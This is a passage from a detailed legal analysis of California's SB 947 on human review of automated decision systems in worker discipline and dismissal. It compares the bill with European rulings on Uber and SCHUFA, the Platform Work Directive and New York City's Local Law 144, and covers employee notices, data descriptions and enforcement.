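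How much effort each answer takes can also affect what reviewers decide. When Beck and colleagues made people correct every figure they rejected, people rejected fewer. An employer that requires written reasons only for rejecting a flag would similarly discourage reviewers from rejecting flags. SB 947 gives reviewers a small incentive to reject flags, because confirming one means sending a notice. That incentive disappears if the software writes and sends the notice.

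**Authority to overrule** is the condition the act comes closest to guaranteeing, because an employer may not use an output once the reviewer has concluded it is wrong. Reviewers still have to be willing to reach that conclusion. In Gaudeul and colleagues' follow-up interviews with 13 of the European professionals, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The act lists grounds for rejecting an output but leaves any further guidance to the employer.

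**Feedback** tells reviewers which of their past decisions were wrong. The European professionals complained that they had none. A manager who dismisses an innocent packer may never learn of the mistake, so has no reason to review the next flag differently. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment with recruiters, found that those working with lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters. This suggests that very good software may produce worse reviewers, because people stop paying attention. SB 947 does not require employers to track whether confirmed flags later prove false, or to tell reviewers when they do.

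An employer can do all of this voluntarily. The emissions experiment suggests that choosing sceptical reviewers would also help, and doing so costs nothing. But an employer that wants quick approvals can choose people who trust the software, since the act only requires a human reviewer.

### How managers judge without software

Defenders of automated systems can fairly point out that managers' own ratings can be unreliable too. According to the research that Rilke and Sliwka review, managers who judge staff by themselves rarely use the lowest ratings, cluster their scores around the middle, and put many more people in the upper range than the lower, so a rating may depend more on the manager than on the work.

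In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), human managers rated 46% of workers "advanced", the top of three levels, while two AI systems each gave that rating to 1%. This is consistent with people being lenient, but it does not show that the software was right. The two systems also disagreed with each other, since one put 11% of workers in the lowest level and the other put 47% there. An employer that replaces a lenient manager with software may only be replacing one arbitrary standard with another.

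There is better evidence that unaided judgment can be worse than an algorithm's when an objective result is available. Government Executive's *Algorithms Make Better Hiring Decisions Than Humans* (2015) reports that, at companies that used an algorithm to rate job applicants, employees it had rated stayed 15% longer than those hired without it. When managers overrode the algorithm to hire someone else, the people they chose tended to leave sooner and were no more productive. Most of the European professionals would also have earned more by always following the AI than they did by making their own choices.

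These results come from hiring, where reviewers have to predict how an applicant will perform. A misconduct flag concerns a past event, which a manager can often investigate. The case for software also depends on the data. According to IZA@LISER Network's *AI as the evaluator* (2026), Rilke and Sliwka found that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, rate performance significantly better than people do when they have objective data. When the information is subjective or ambiguous, the models avoid low ratings and give mostly middling ones, much as human supervisors do.

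Inconsistency also helps workers in one way, because different managers make different mistakes. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes research on employers that share a single hiring vendor. People who applied to several of them were more likely to be rejected everywhere than if each company had decided independently. Among those who submitted four applications, 10% were rejected every time. Similarly, if software misreads how a packer works, every supervisor who uses it will see the same flag, whereas a packer rated unfairly by one supervisor may do better under another.

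SB 947's review and notice requirements don't apply to managers who decide without software, so an employer that finds the requirements troublesome could stop using software for discipline and rely on managers' own judgment, including their leniency and favouritism. Workers would gain if the software's data leaves out relevant facts and managers ask questions, but they could lose if the data is sound and the manager holds a grudge.

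## How European law treats dismissal by algorithm

Since 2021, European courts have been deciding whether software alone dismissed someone. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and SB 947 uses the same word without defining it. The European rulings show what proof judges may expect from a company that claims a human checked the software's output, though they don't bind California courts.

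### The rule in Article 22

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website for legal scholars, Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision that is about an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal effects or significantly affects the person. Dismissal easily meets the last condition. A single written warning might not, although it would normally count as discipline under SB 947.

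The article is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treats it as a prohibition in principle. It therefore protects people even if they don't invoke it, according to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows.

TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists three exceptions. A company may leave a decision to software if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law allows it. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The human intervention can come after the software has decided. SB 947 is stricter on this point, because neither an employee's consent nor a later review makes it lawful to rely solely on software.

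A company can also stay outside Article 22 by involving a human before the decision. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, this person's role must be more than symbolic, and they must have the authority and competence to change the decision (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). In a March 2025 draft, the Dutch data protection authority added that reviewers must use that authority when a case calls for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). SB 947 requires only "a human", though it bars the employer from using an output that this person has rejected.

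The European rule may become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposed text would let a company leave a decision entirely to software even if a human could have made it.

### The Uber drivers and the Kraków risk team

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued the fullest European ruling on dismissal by software on 4 April 2023. Four Uber drivers had each received a message that the company had closed their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the messages did not specify what the driver had done, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati.

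Uber denied that software had made the decisions. Its program applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, but employees on a risk team then investigated each case. Under internal protocols, they had to look at facts beyond the software's information and could close an account only if two of them agreed. The team worked in Kraków, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, and had no personal contact with most of the drivers.

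The Amsterdam District Court had accepted this explanation on 11 March 2021, finding that the decisions followed meaningful human intervention, as De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports. The appeal court reached the opposite conclusion about the same two-person review for three of the drivers. It found that Uber had not shown how the employees influenced the outcome, and it saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. It also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the suspension permanent. The review was therefore little more than a "purely symbolic act", a phrase quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

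The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver in person before closing the account, and the driver did not dispute that the interview took place. The court found that the interview made it plausible that a human had really been involved.

The two courts seem to have differed mainly over proof. The lower court accepted a description of the procedure, while the appeal court wanted to know what the staff had done in each case. Uber's two-person procedure, as described, went beyond the minimum under SB 947. But an employer in California may also have to prove that it followed the rules, and a written policy would be weak proof if nobody can say what the reviewer looked at. The Dutch case suggests that a short, dated note of an interview would be better evidence than a long protocol.

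SB 947 lets a reviewer rely on the system's own data, so the Amsterdam ruling does not establish that California employers must interview employees. The court was applying a regulation that gives people a right to express their view, so the absence of the drivers' views from the file mattered more than it might in California.

In another Dutch case, often cited as a stronger win for drivers, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber on 14 April 2021 to restore the accounts of drivers the company had removed through automated decisions, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Five of the six drivers were British and one was Dutch. Uber said it had not known about the case and that the court had ruled in its absence, according to IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says*.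 The default judgment shows that a court can order reinstatement under the GDPR, but it is poor evidence of what counts as meaningful review, because nobody argued Uber's side.

### What the drivers won

In the 2023 appeals, the drivers relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The court ordered Uber to disclose, at an aggregate level, the factors behind the deactivations and how much weight each had. The explanation had to be full enough for the drivers to understand the reasons for the decision.

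Uber objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters get around its checks. The concern is reasonable, since a driver who knows exactly which pattern triggers a flag can avoid it and keep cheating. The court answered that the objection did not justify withholding everything, because Uber could give a partial explanation and still protect its methods.

The court issued two other rulings that day, one on Uber's wider use of algorithms and one on Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. The Ola drivers asked about their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how the app allocated rides, according to WageIndicator. The court granted most of these requests too. Its rulings treated several processes short of deactivation as automated decisions, including allocating rides and calculating fares. SB 947's review and notice duties would not cover ride allocation or fare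 calculation.

The drivers had a right to an explanation only because the court found that no human had meaningfully taken part in the decisions. The court limited the right to decisions that fall under Article 22, so the driver whom Uber interviewed did not get an explanation. Metikoš criticizes this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes, and notes that the Austrian data protection authority took a broader view in 2020. California's law partly avoids this problem by entitling employees to a notice and, on request, a description of their data, even though a human has reviewed the decision. The description does not have to include the weights that the Amsterdam court ordered Uber to disclose.

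Uber did not comply with the order for two of the drivers. On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that the company had only given more details of its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed, and had explained nothing about the automated part. Penalties of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000, and the judge refused to cap them. The judge wrote that Uber might be withholding information deliberately to avoid giving "an insight into its business and revenue model". These details come from *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the case.

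### The 2026 fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million, the largest European penalty for automated deactivation, for automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them. The fine followed a complaint from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

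The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

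Because the regulator found no human involvement, its decision offers little guidance on the harder question of when human review is adequate. It is more useful on temporary measures. A driver whose account is restored after three days has still lost three days' income, and the regulator treated that loss as a significant effect. A California employer that lets software suspend employees without pay "pending review" would face a similar argument, though it could reply that the suspension only preserves the situation while a manager investigates.

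Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The regulator based the amount on the company's turnover. At SB 947's rate of $500 per violation, 126 unlawful dismissals would bring $63,000 in penalties if each counted as one violation. That total excludes the temporary suspensions and the other years, so it is not directly comparable to the European fine, but no plausible adjustment would bring the two amounts close.

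### When a score is itself the decision

The Uber cases concerned a company that used its own software. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, one company produced a score and another acted on it. A bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a low score for her ability to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision about her, because the bank was free to decide whether to lend.

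The CJEU disagreed, holding that producing the score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that the presence of a bank employee did not change the result because the employee nearly always followed the score. A narrower reading would have left a gap, since SCHUFA could have said that the bank decided, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

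Suppose a call centre's managers dismiss 98 of every 100 workers whom a vendor's score marks for dismissal. By the CJEU's reasoning, the score could be a solely automated decision even though a manager signed each dismissal letter. Under SB 947, the call centre would probably be relying primarily on the vendor's software, but it could lawfully follow all 98 recommendations if a human had corroborated each one. The vendor would have no duties under the bill, unlike SCHUFA under EU law.

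California courts have less reason than the CJEU to read "solely" broadly. Article 22 gives a person no protection if the decision was not based solely on automated processing, whereas SB 947's duties for primary reliance can still apply to such a decision. An employer's lawyer could fairly argue that reading "solely" to include the 98 dismissals would leave almost no decisions for those duties to cover.

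The SCHUFA case is a better guide to the word "primarily", because to "draw strongly" on a score is close to relying on it primarily. The case also suggests a way to prove such reliance from the record of past decisions. A call centre that describes the score as one factor among several would have trouble explaining why its managers almost never depart from it. But this pattern is not conclusive for any one employee. If 98 of the 100 recommendations were right, a careful manager who interviewed everybody would have followed those 98 too. The investigator would still need to find out what the manager did in that employee's case.

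### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted separate rules for app-based work, the Platform Work Directive, in 2024. The directive covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, and its rules on algorithms apply whether or not the worker is an employee. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

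The directive is more specific than Article 22 about what humans must do. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or make another decision that harms the worker as much. The directive makes no exception for workers who consent. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. Platforms must have enough staff with the training and authority to override the software, and may not punish them for doing so. SB 947 has no equivalent requirements for training or staffing.

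A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person who has the authority to deal with it. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes the worker's account, it must give written reasons by the day this takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

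These duties on explanation apply even to decisions that software merely "supported", so a platform gains less by arguing about how much a human contributed. The driver whom Uber interviewed would have been entitled to reasons. SB 947 requires a check before the decision but does not give the employee a second review afterwards. Such a review can matter a great deal. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on workers' own accounts and does not show how well European platforms would review such cases.

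The directive does not specify how carefully a human must review a case before deciding it. A platform could have an employee approve a list of deactivations each morning and claim that a human made every decision. The Amsterdam ruling gives workers a good argument against that claim, but courts have not yet applied the ruling to the directive.

Most EU workers cannot use these rights yet. A directive sets out what national law must achieve, and each member state has to write it into its own legislation. Only four of the 27 states met the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The four are Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Around ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and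 the Czech Republic had adopted some parts. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight states without a published draft, including Germany and Denmark.

Until those states act, a courier in Berlin generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform, although German courts should interpret existing law in line with it where they can. The GDPR already applies directly in every member state because it is a regulation. The Commission can take states that are late to the CJEU, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a directive on whistle-blowers.

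The food-delivery cases that Simet and Bacciarelli describe mostly concern matters other than deactivation, such as whether couriers are employees. The case closest to deactivation is a 2020 ruling against Deliveroo by a court in Bologna. Deliveroo's system reduced access to shifts for couriers who missed work, even if they were ill or on strike, so couriers could lose income without losing their accounts.

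### Limits of the comparison

European data protection law protects anyone whose personal data a company processes, including the self-employed, so the Uber drivers did not have to prove that they were employees. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to give all Uber drivers employee status, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers*, but they keep their rights under Article 22. Most drivers for such apps in California are contractors, whom SB 947 does not protect. SB 947 mainly helps warehouse, office and shop staff, whom the Platform Work Directive does not cover unless they work through a platform.

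Individuals can also bring their own cases in Europe. The Amsterdam drivers sued with their union's help, and a Swiss digital-rights group told Reuters it was preparing a class action to seek compensation from Uber. California's legislature removed the employee's right to sue for damages from SB 947 before passing it, so the law depends much more on whether officials choose to act. Private cases can be slow, though. The Uber drivers first won on appeal in 2023, more than two years after going to court, and six months later two of them still had no proper explanation.

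The most important difference from California is that European countries generally require an employer to have a valid reason for dismissing an employee, whether or not software is involved. In the Netherlands, the employer usually also needs advance approval from a court or a state agency, unless the employee agrees to leave. An employee who shows that a fraud flag was wrong may therefore have removed the only ground for the dismissal. The self-employed have much weaker protection, but Uber had at least accused its drivers of breaking their contracts, and they could contest that accusation. An at-will employee in California who disproved the flag could still be dismissed.

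## The notice to the worker and the description of the data

Employees can't dispute a software flag they don't know about, so Section 1524 of SB 947 requires a written notice from any employer that relied primarily on an automated decision system (ADS) to discipline or dismiss someone. Section 1522(d) lets the employee ask for a description of the data behind the decision.

### When and how the notice arrives

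Under section 1524, which GovBuddy reprints, the employer must provide this "postuse notice" when it informs the employee of the decision. If a manager dismisses someone in a meeting, a notice that arrives three days later is late. The duty covers warnings as well as dismissals, so an employee who gets three warnings based mainly on software should get three notices.

The notice must be a separate, stand-alone communication in plain language, so a paragraph in a severance agreement doesn't qualify. The employer may send it by email or hyperlink if the method is simple and easy to use. That condition could matter on the day of a dismissal. Ibrahim Diallo, the developer whose contract lapsed in a computer system, could not log in to most of his accounts by the next day, and a link that required a company login would have been useless to him. The act doesn't require employers to use a personal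 email address, but an employee could fairly argue that a method is not easy to use if the employer has just revoked access to it.

The employer must write the notice in the language it routinely uses with employees, so a worker who reads only Punjabi will get it in English if the workplace runs in English. An employer that complies is excused from most similar notices under other state laws.

The notice must contain four pieces of information:

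1. The employer relied primarily on an ADS to make the decision.
2. A human reviewed the decision and corroborated the ADS output.
3. The employee may contact a human, whose details the employer gives, for more information about the decision and the right to a description of the data.
4. The employer may not retaliate against the employee for exercising rights under the law.

If an employer skipped the human review, its notice will either falsely state that the review took place or be incomplete.

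The wording about the contact person is ambiguous. Read narrowly, it requires only a contact who can explain the right to a description, so a notice might never mention the right itself. CDF Labor Law reads it as requiring the employer to explain the right in the notice, which is safer and takes one sentence. The contact must be a human, not a chatbot, but the act doesn't require this person to know the case, see the records or have any power over the decision. The human support staff who handled Pa Edrissa Manjang's complaint at Uber Eats had no access to his face-check records.

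### A sample notice

Suppose a warehouse dismisses a packer, Dana Ruiz, mainly because her productivity score stayed below its target for four weeks. A manager has compared the score with her scan log and approved the dismissal. The following notice would probably satisfy section 1524:

> **Notice about an automated decision system**
>
> 4 August 2027
>
> Dear Dana Ruiz,
>
> Today we told you that we are ending your employment. We relied primarily on an automated decision system to make that decision. A person reviewed the decision and confirmed the system's output. You have the right to a description of your own data that the system used. To request it, or to learn more about the decision, call Lee Okafor in Human Resources at 555-0142. The law prohibits us from retaliating against you for using your rights under Part 5.5.5 of the California Labor Code.

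The notice has fewer than 100 words and does not include the word "productivity." An at-will employer generally doesn't have to give a reason for a dismissal, so the dismissal letter may not mention the worker's productivity either.

| What Ruiz learns | What Ruiz does not learn |
|---|---|
| Software was the main basis for her dismissal | What the software measured, her score and the target she missed |
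| According to the employer, a person checked the decision | Who checked it, what evidence they used and how long they took |
| Whom to call | Whether that person can change anything |
| She may ask for a description of her data | Which product generated the score, and which company sold it |
| The employer may not punish her for using her rights | That she can complain to the Labor Commissioner |

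The last omission may be the most serious, because SB 947 depends on public officials to enforce it and the employer doesn't have to mention them. A careful employer could add the commissioner's phone number, or the score and the dates it covers, but doing so would help Ruiz build a case against the employer.

### The description of the data

Section 1522(d) entitles Ruiz to a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about her that the system used. The right belongs to an "employee", which Ruiz no longer is, but it expressly covers termination decisions and would be nearly useless for them if it excluded people who had lost their jobs. It also doesn't depend on receiving a notice, so a worker who suspects that software was behind a warning can ask for the description, although the employer may answer that it didn't rely primarily on the software and therefore owes no description.

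The act does not define "meaningful" or "objective". "Data about your productivity" is surely too vague. A list of every gap of more than ten minutes between scans, with its date and length, would let Ruiz recognize the afternoon when her scanner broke. Disputes are more likely over descriptions in between, such as "the times of all scans under your login from 5 July to 1 August", which is accurate but gives her nothing to check. Ruiz could argue that a description she can't compare with her own memory is not meaningful. The employer has a reasonable response, because the legislature replaced a right to a copy of the data with a right to a description, and presumably meant employers to provide less than the data itself.

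The right covers the data that the system used. The system produced Ruiz's score, so the employer can usually withhold it. The distinction is harder to apply when one program uses another's output. If a second program took in Ruiz's weekly scores and recommended her dismissal, those scores were data that it used. The act's definition of "employee data" includes information inferred about an employee, which supports treating the scores as her own data.

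The employer doesn't have to disclose the target, the vendor's name or the reviewer's evidence either. If the reviewer interviewed a supervisor, SB 947 gives Ruiz no right to know what the supervisor said. The bill also sets no deadline for the reply. A court might expect an answer within a reasonable time, but Ruiz has no date after which she can safely call the employer late.

Section 1522(e) requires the employer to anonymize other people's personal information in the description. If software scored a hotel receptionist on customer reviews, the hotel could describe "a complaint on 3 July about a slow check-in" and leave out the guest's name. Anonymizing is harder in a café with four staff, where the content of a peer review may identify its writer even without a name. Removing enough detail to hide the colleague could also remove what the employee needs to answer the criticism. The act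 has no rule for that conflict beyond the duty to anonymize.

Comparisons with colleagues are a bigger problem. Suppose Ruiz packs 52 items an hour, all of them furniture, and the software marks her down because the warehouse average is 80 items, mostly phone cases. Her own data is correct, but she is being compared with the wrong people. The employer doesn't have to describe the comparison group because her right covers only her own data.

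### What the employee can do next

A good description can still expose a plain factual error, such as scans under Ruiz's login on a day when she was on leave. She can report the error to the contact person, but SB 947 gives her no right of appeal to the employer, which has no duty to answer her or reopen the case. Section 1522(c) prohibits an employer from using an output that its reviewer has judged wrong, but it applies only when the employer is making a decision and doesn't require the employer to revisit an old one.

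An objection is more useful to an employee who still has the job. If Ruiz had received only a warning, a written objection would have put the broken scanner on record before the software counted the same flag again. A later reviewer who read the objection would have had good reason to reject the flag. The ban on retaliation also matters more to an employee who can still be demoted or suspended.

Ruiz can also complain to the Labor Commissioner and use the notice as evidence, because in it the employer admits that it relied primarily on an ADS. If she suspects discrimination, the same admission gives a lawyer a reason to seek the score and the reviewer's notes in a lawsuit under civil rights law.

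Employees whose employers ignore the law altogether have the least information to act on. A company that lets software dismiss people without review is unlikely to send them a notice admitting that software made the decision.

### New York City's experience with self-assessment

Even an employer that intends to comply must first judge how much it relied on a score. If it concludes that the score was one factor among several, it sends no notice, and in most cases nobody else will review that conclusion.

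The closest evidence on this kind of duty comes from New York City's Local Law 144. The law requires employers to get an independent bias audit of the hiring and promotion tools it covers, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the department's guidance. The duties depend on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output, as with primary reliance in California.

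For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, as if they were looking for work. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and checked its profiles on two job sites. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, including 14 reports and 12 notices from the 267 employers with openings in the city. The researchers then contacted employers to check for anything the students had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

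These figures do not establish that 95% of employers broke the law. Some had no such tool. Others may have sent the notice only to applicants, and the students did not apply. The sample also came largely from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it underrepresents warehouses and shops. The researchers use the term "null compliance" to mean that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are violating the law. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties because they describe their decisions differently. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who wrote a book on hiring algorithms, told SHRM that the law was "absolutely toothless" and that low compliance was unsurprising given employers' discretion.

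The published audit results were also better than auditors would have expected. An audit compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people who worked in auditing estimated that many of the tools on the market, if not most, would fall below that level. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply by publishing a poor result, but that result may give evidence to people suing the employer for discrimination.

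A California employer has a similar reason to stay silent, because sending the notice means admitting primary reliance on an automated system to someone who may have just lost a job. But sending a short notice costs much less than commissioning an audit every year, so employers have less to gain by avoiding it. Violations may be harder to detect in California, because each notice goes privately to one employee, so students can't look for it on company websites, and SB 947 doesn't require employers to report how many notices they send.

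New York's regulator did not make up for the weakness of self-assessment. The state comptroller examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached DCWP. This may help explain why *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also lists incomplete documentation among the failings. The comptroller's findings concern the agency's work, so the number of employers breaking the law is still unknown.

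DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has since gained staff, money and a research and analytics division under a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, and advises companies to inventory their automated employment tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

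Local Law 144's test for which tools it covers appears likely to stay the same for now. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists no change to the rules under the law, though it plans rules on the wrongful deactivation of ride-hailing drivers and delivery workers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) still describes the law's efficacy as limited, but it cites earlier research on null compliance and provides no new count of employers. Repeating the 2023 search would help show whether tougher enforcement has changed what employers publish.

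### Notice before use or after the decision

SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have required notice before an employer used an ADS. In his veto, quoted by Crowell & Moring, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) notes that SB 947 replaced this advance notice with notice after the decision.

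Businesses' main argument is about the volume of notices. An employer with 500 staff and a dozen tools for scheduling, timekeeping and performance might have to describe those tools to everyone and update the notice whenever one changed, even if it dismissed only five people a year based on a score. Employees may also stop reading notices that arrive often, and are much more likely to read one that comes with a dismissal. *Null Compliance* cites research in which disclosure rules helped only some people in some circumstances and sometimes backfired. The students who took part in the study struggled to tell New York's notices apart from privacy policies and diversity statements.

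By then, however, the employer has made its decision. If Ruiz had known in July that the warehouse counted gaps between scans as idle time, she could have reported the broken scanner that afternoon, while a supervisor could still look at it. Her colleagues or a union could have challenged the measure before anyone lost a job over it. Employers can object that some people will game a measure they know about, for example by scanning an item twice to fill a gap, which is a real risk but a weak reason to keep a disciplinary standard secret. California already forbids employers at large warehouse distribution centres from punishing workers for missing a quota the employer never disclosed.

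Earlier notice would still let employers make the initial judgment about whether their tools count, as they do in New York, which requires notice before use. It would probably help more to require notice whenever the person deciding on discipline had seen an ADS output about the employee. Investigators could check that more easily than how much weight the output carried. The rule would not cover ordinary scheduling apps unless managers used their output for discipline, which answers much of the objection in the veto. However, some employees would receive notices about scores that hardly affected the decision.

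## Enforcement, burden of proof and costs

Suppose Dana Ruiz, the packer dismissed over a low productivity score, gets no notice and suspects that nobody checked the score. SB 947 lets her complain to the Labor Commissioner, and public officials mostly decide what happens after that.

### From complaint to citation

Under section 1526.1(a), as reprinted by GovBuddy, the commissioner "may enforce this part", so the commissioner can investigate Ruiz's complaint or decline it. The text read "shall" until the last round of amendments, on 21 August. Even an office with a duty to enforce has to choose which complaints to investigate, so the change is smaller than it looks. But Ruiz would now find it very hard to persuade a court that the commissioner must act on her complaint.

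During an investigation, the commissioner may order temporary relief to mitigate a violation or "maintain the status quo". An order to stop sending automatic warnings would easily fit that wording. An order to put Ruiz back on the payroll is more doubtful, since the warehouse would argue that her dismissal is already the status quo.

The act uses the procedures in four older sections of the Labor Code. Section 98.3 lets the commissioner sue on behalf of workers who can't afford a lawyer. Sections 98.7 and 98.74 cover complaints and citations for retaliation, and section 1197.1 covers citations for paying less than the minimum wage. SB 947 doesn't specify which of them applies to a missed review. An employer that receives a citation can contest it at a hearing before the commissioner's office and then ask a court to review the result. The commissioner can also file a civil action.

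CDF Labor Law tells employers that the commissioner can impose "remedies such as reinstatement". The new part of the Labor Code doesn't mention reinstatement or back pay, so that power would have to come from the borrowed sections. Section 98.7 provides for both, but it was written for people whose employers punished them for asserting a right. Ruiz's lawyer could argue that SB 947 extends those remedies to a dismissal without review. The employer could answer that the act borrows only the procedures, and that an at-will employee had no right to keep the job. Until the commissioner or a court settles this, Ruiz can't count on getting her job back even if she proves that nobody checked her score.

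### The ban on retaliation

Section 1526 bars an employer from dismissing, threatening to dismiss, demoting, suspending or otherwise punishing an employee for using rights under the act. The protection covers filing a complaint, alleging a violation, cooperating with an investigation and helping to enforce the act "in any manner". The section doesn't require an allegation to be correct. If one of Ruiz's former colleagues tells an investigator that the scanners often broke, the warehouse may not cut that colleague's shifts in response.

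An employee punished for complaining is in a stronger position than Ruiz, because the retaliation procedures suit such a case and ordinarily allow reinstatement. In some cases, California law also presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a complaint, though the employer can rebut this. An employer that dismisses one worker without review and then dismisses another for reporting it may therefore face more serious consequences for the second dismissal.

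### Public prosecutors

Section 1526.1(b) lets public prosecutors, including the attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys, enforce the act under a separate chapter of the Labor Code. They don't have to wait for the commissioner, which could help workers in a city whose attorney takes an interest in employment cases.

As enacted in 2023, that chapter expires on 1 January 2029, 18 months after SB 947 begins to apply. Prosecutors would then lose this route unless the legislature extends the chapter. The attorney general's department reported that the July version of the bill would have "no significant impact" on its costs, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis of 5 August, which CalMatters reproduces. The committee took this to mean that the department was unlikely to bring more civil actions as a prosecutor.

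### How the burden of proof shifts

Whoever brings a civil case normally has to prove it. Section 1526.1(c) changes this for alleged violations of section 1522(b) or (c), which cover sole reliance, the human review and the use of rejected outputs. Once someone has shown that an ADS "was used" to make the decision, the employer must prove one of two things:

- it did not rely primarily on the ADS; or
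- it complied with sections 1522 and 1524.

Suppose an investigator finds that Ruiz's manager opened her score on a dashboard ten minutes before writing the dismissal letter. The manager claims the reason was lateness, but there are no attendance records or notes, and the manager has since left the company. Without the burden shift, the commissioner might lose for lack of evidence about how much the score mattered. Under section 1526.1(c), the employer should lose, because it must show that the score was not the main reason and has no evidence of that. The act sets no special standard of proof, so the usual civil standard of "more likely than not" should apply.

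The clause requires only that the employer used the ADS, regardless of how much weight the output carried in the decision. An employer might argue that glancing at a dashboard isn't using it "to make" a decision. If that argument succeeded, it would defeat much of the clause's purpose, because the commissioner would have to prove how much the score mattered before the employer had to prove anything.

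If the employer sent a postuse notice, it has already admitted that it relied primarily on an automated system, and it has to prove that it complied. The notice's statement that a human reviewed the decision is only the employer's assertion, so the employer would also need a record of the review.

Suppose the manager interviewed Ruiz, checked the scan log against camera footage and confirmed that she was slow, but nobody sent the notice. The employer did everything that section 1522(b) requires. But under a literal reading of the second option, it has failed to answer a claim about the review because it can't prove that it complied with section 1524. A court might avoid this odd result by asking only whether the employer complied with the duty at issue. The employer would still owe a penalty for the missing notice.

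The burden does not shift for the banned uses in section 1522(a), for retaliation, or for a claim only about a missing notice or a refused description of the data. An official who brings a case only about a missing notice has to prove that the employer relied primarily on the ADS. Adding a claim that nobody reviewed the decision would usually make sense, because the employer would then have to produce its evidence.

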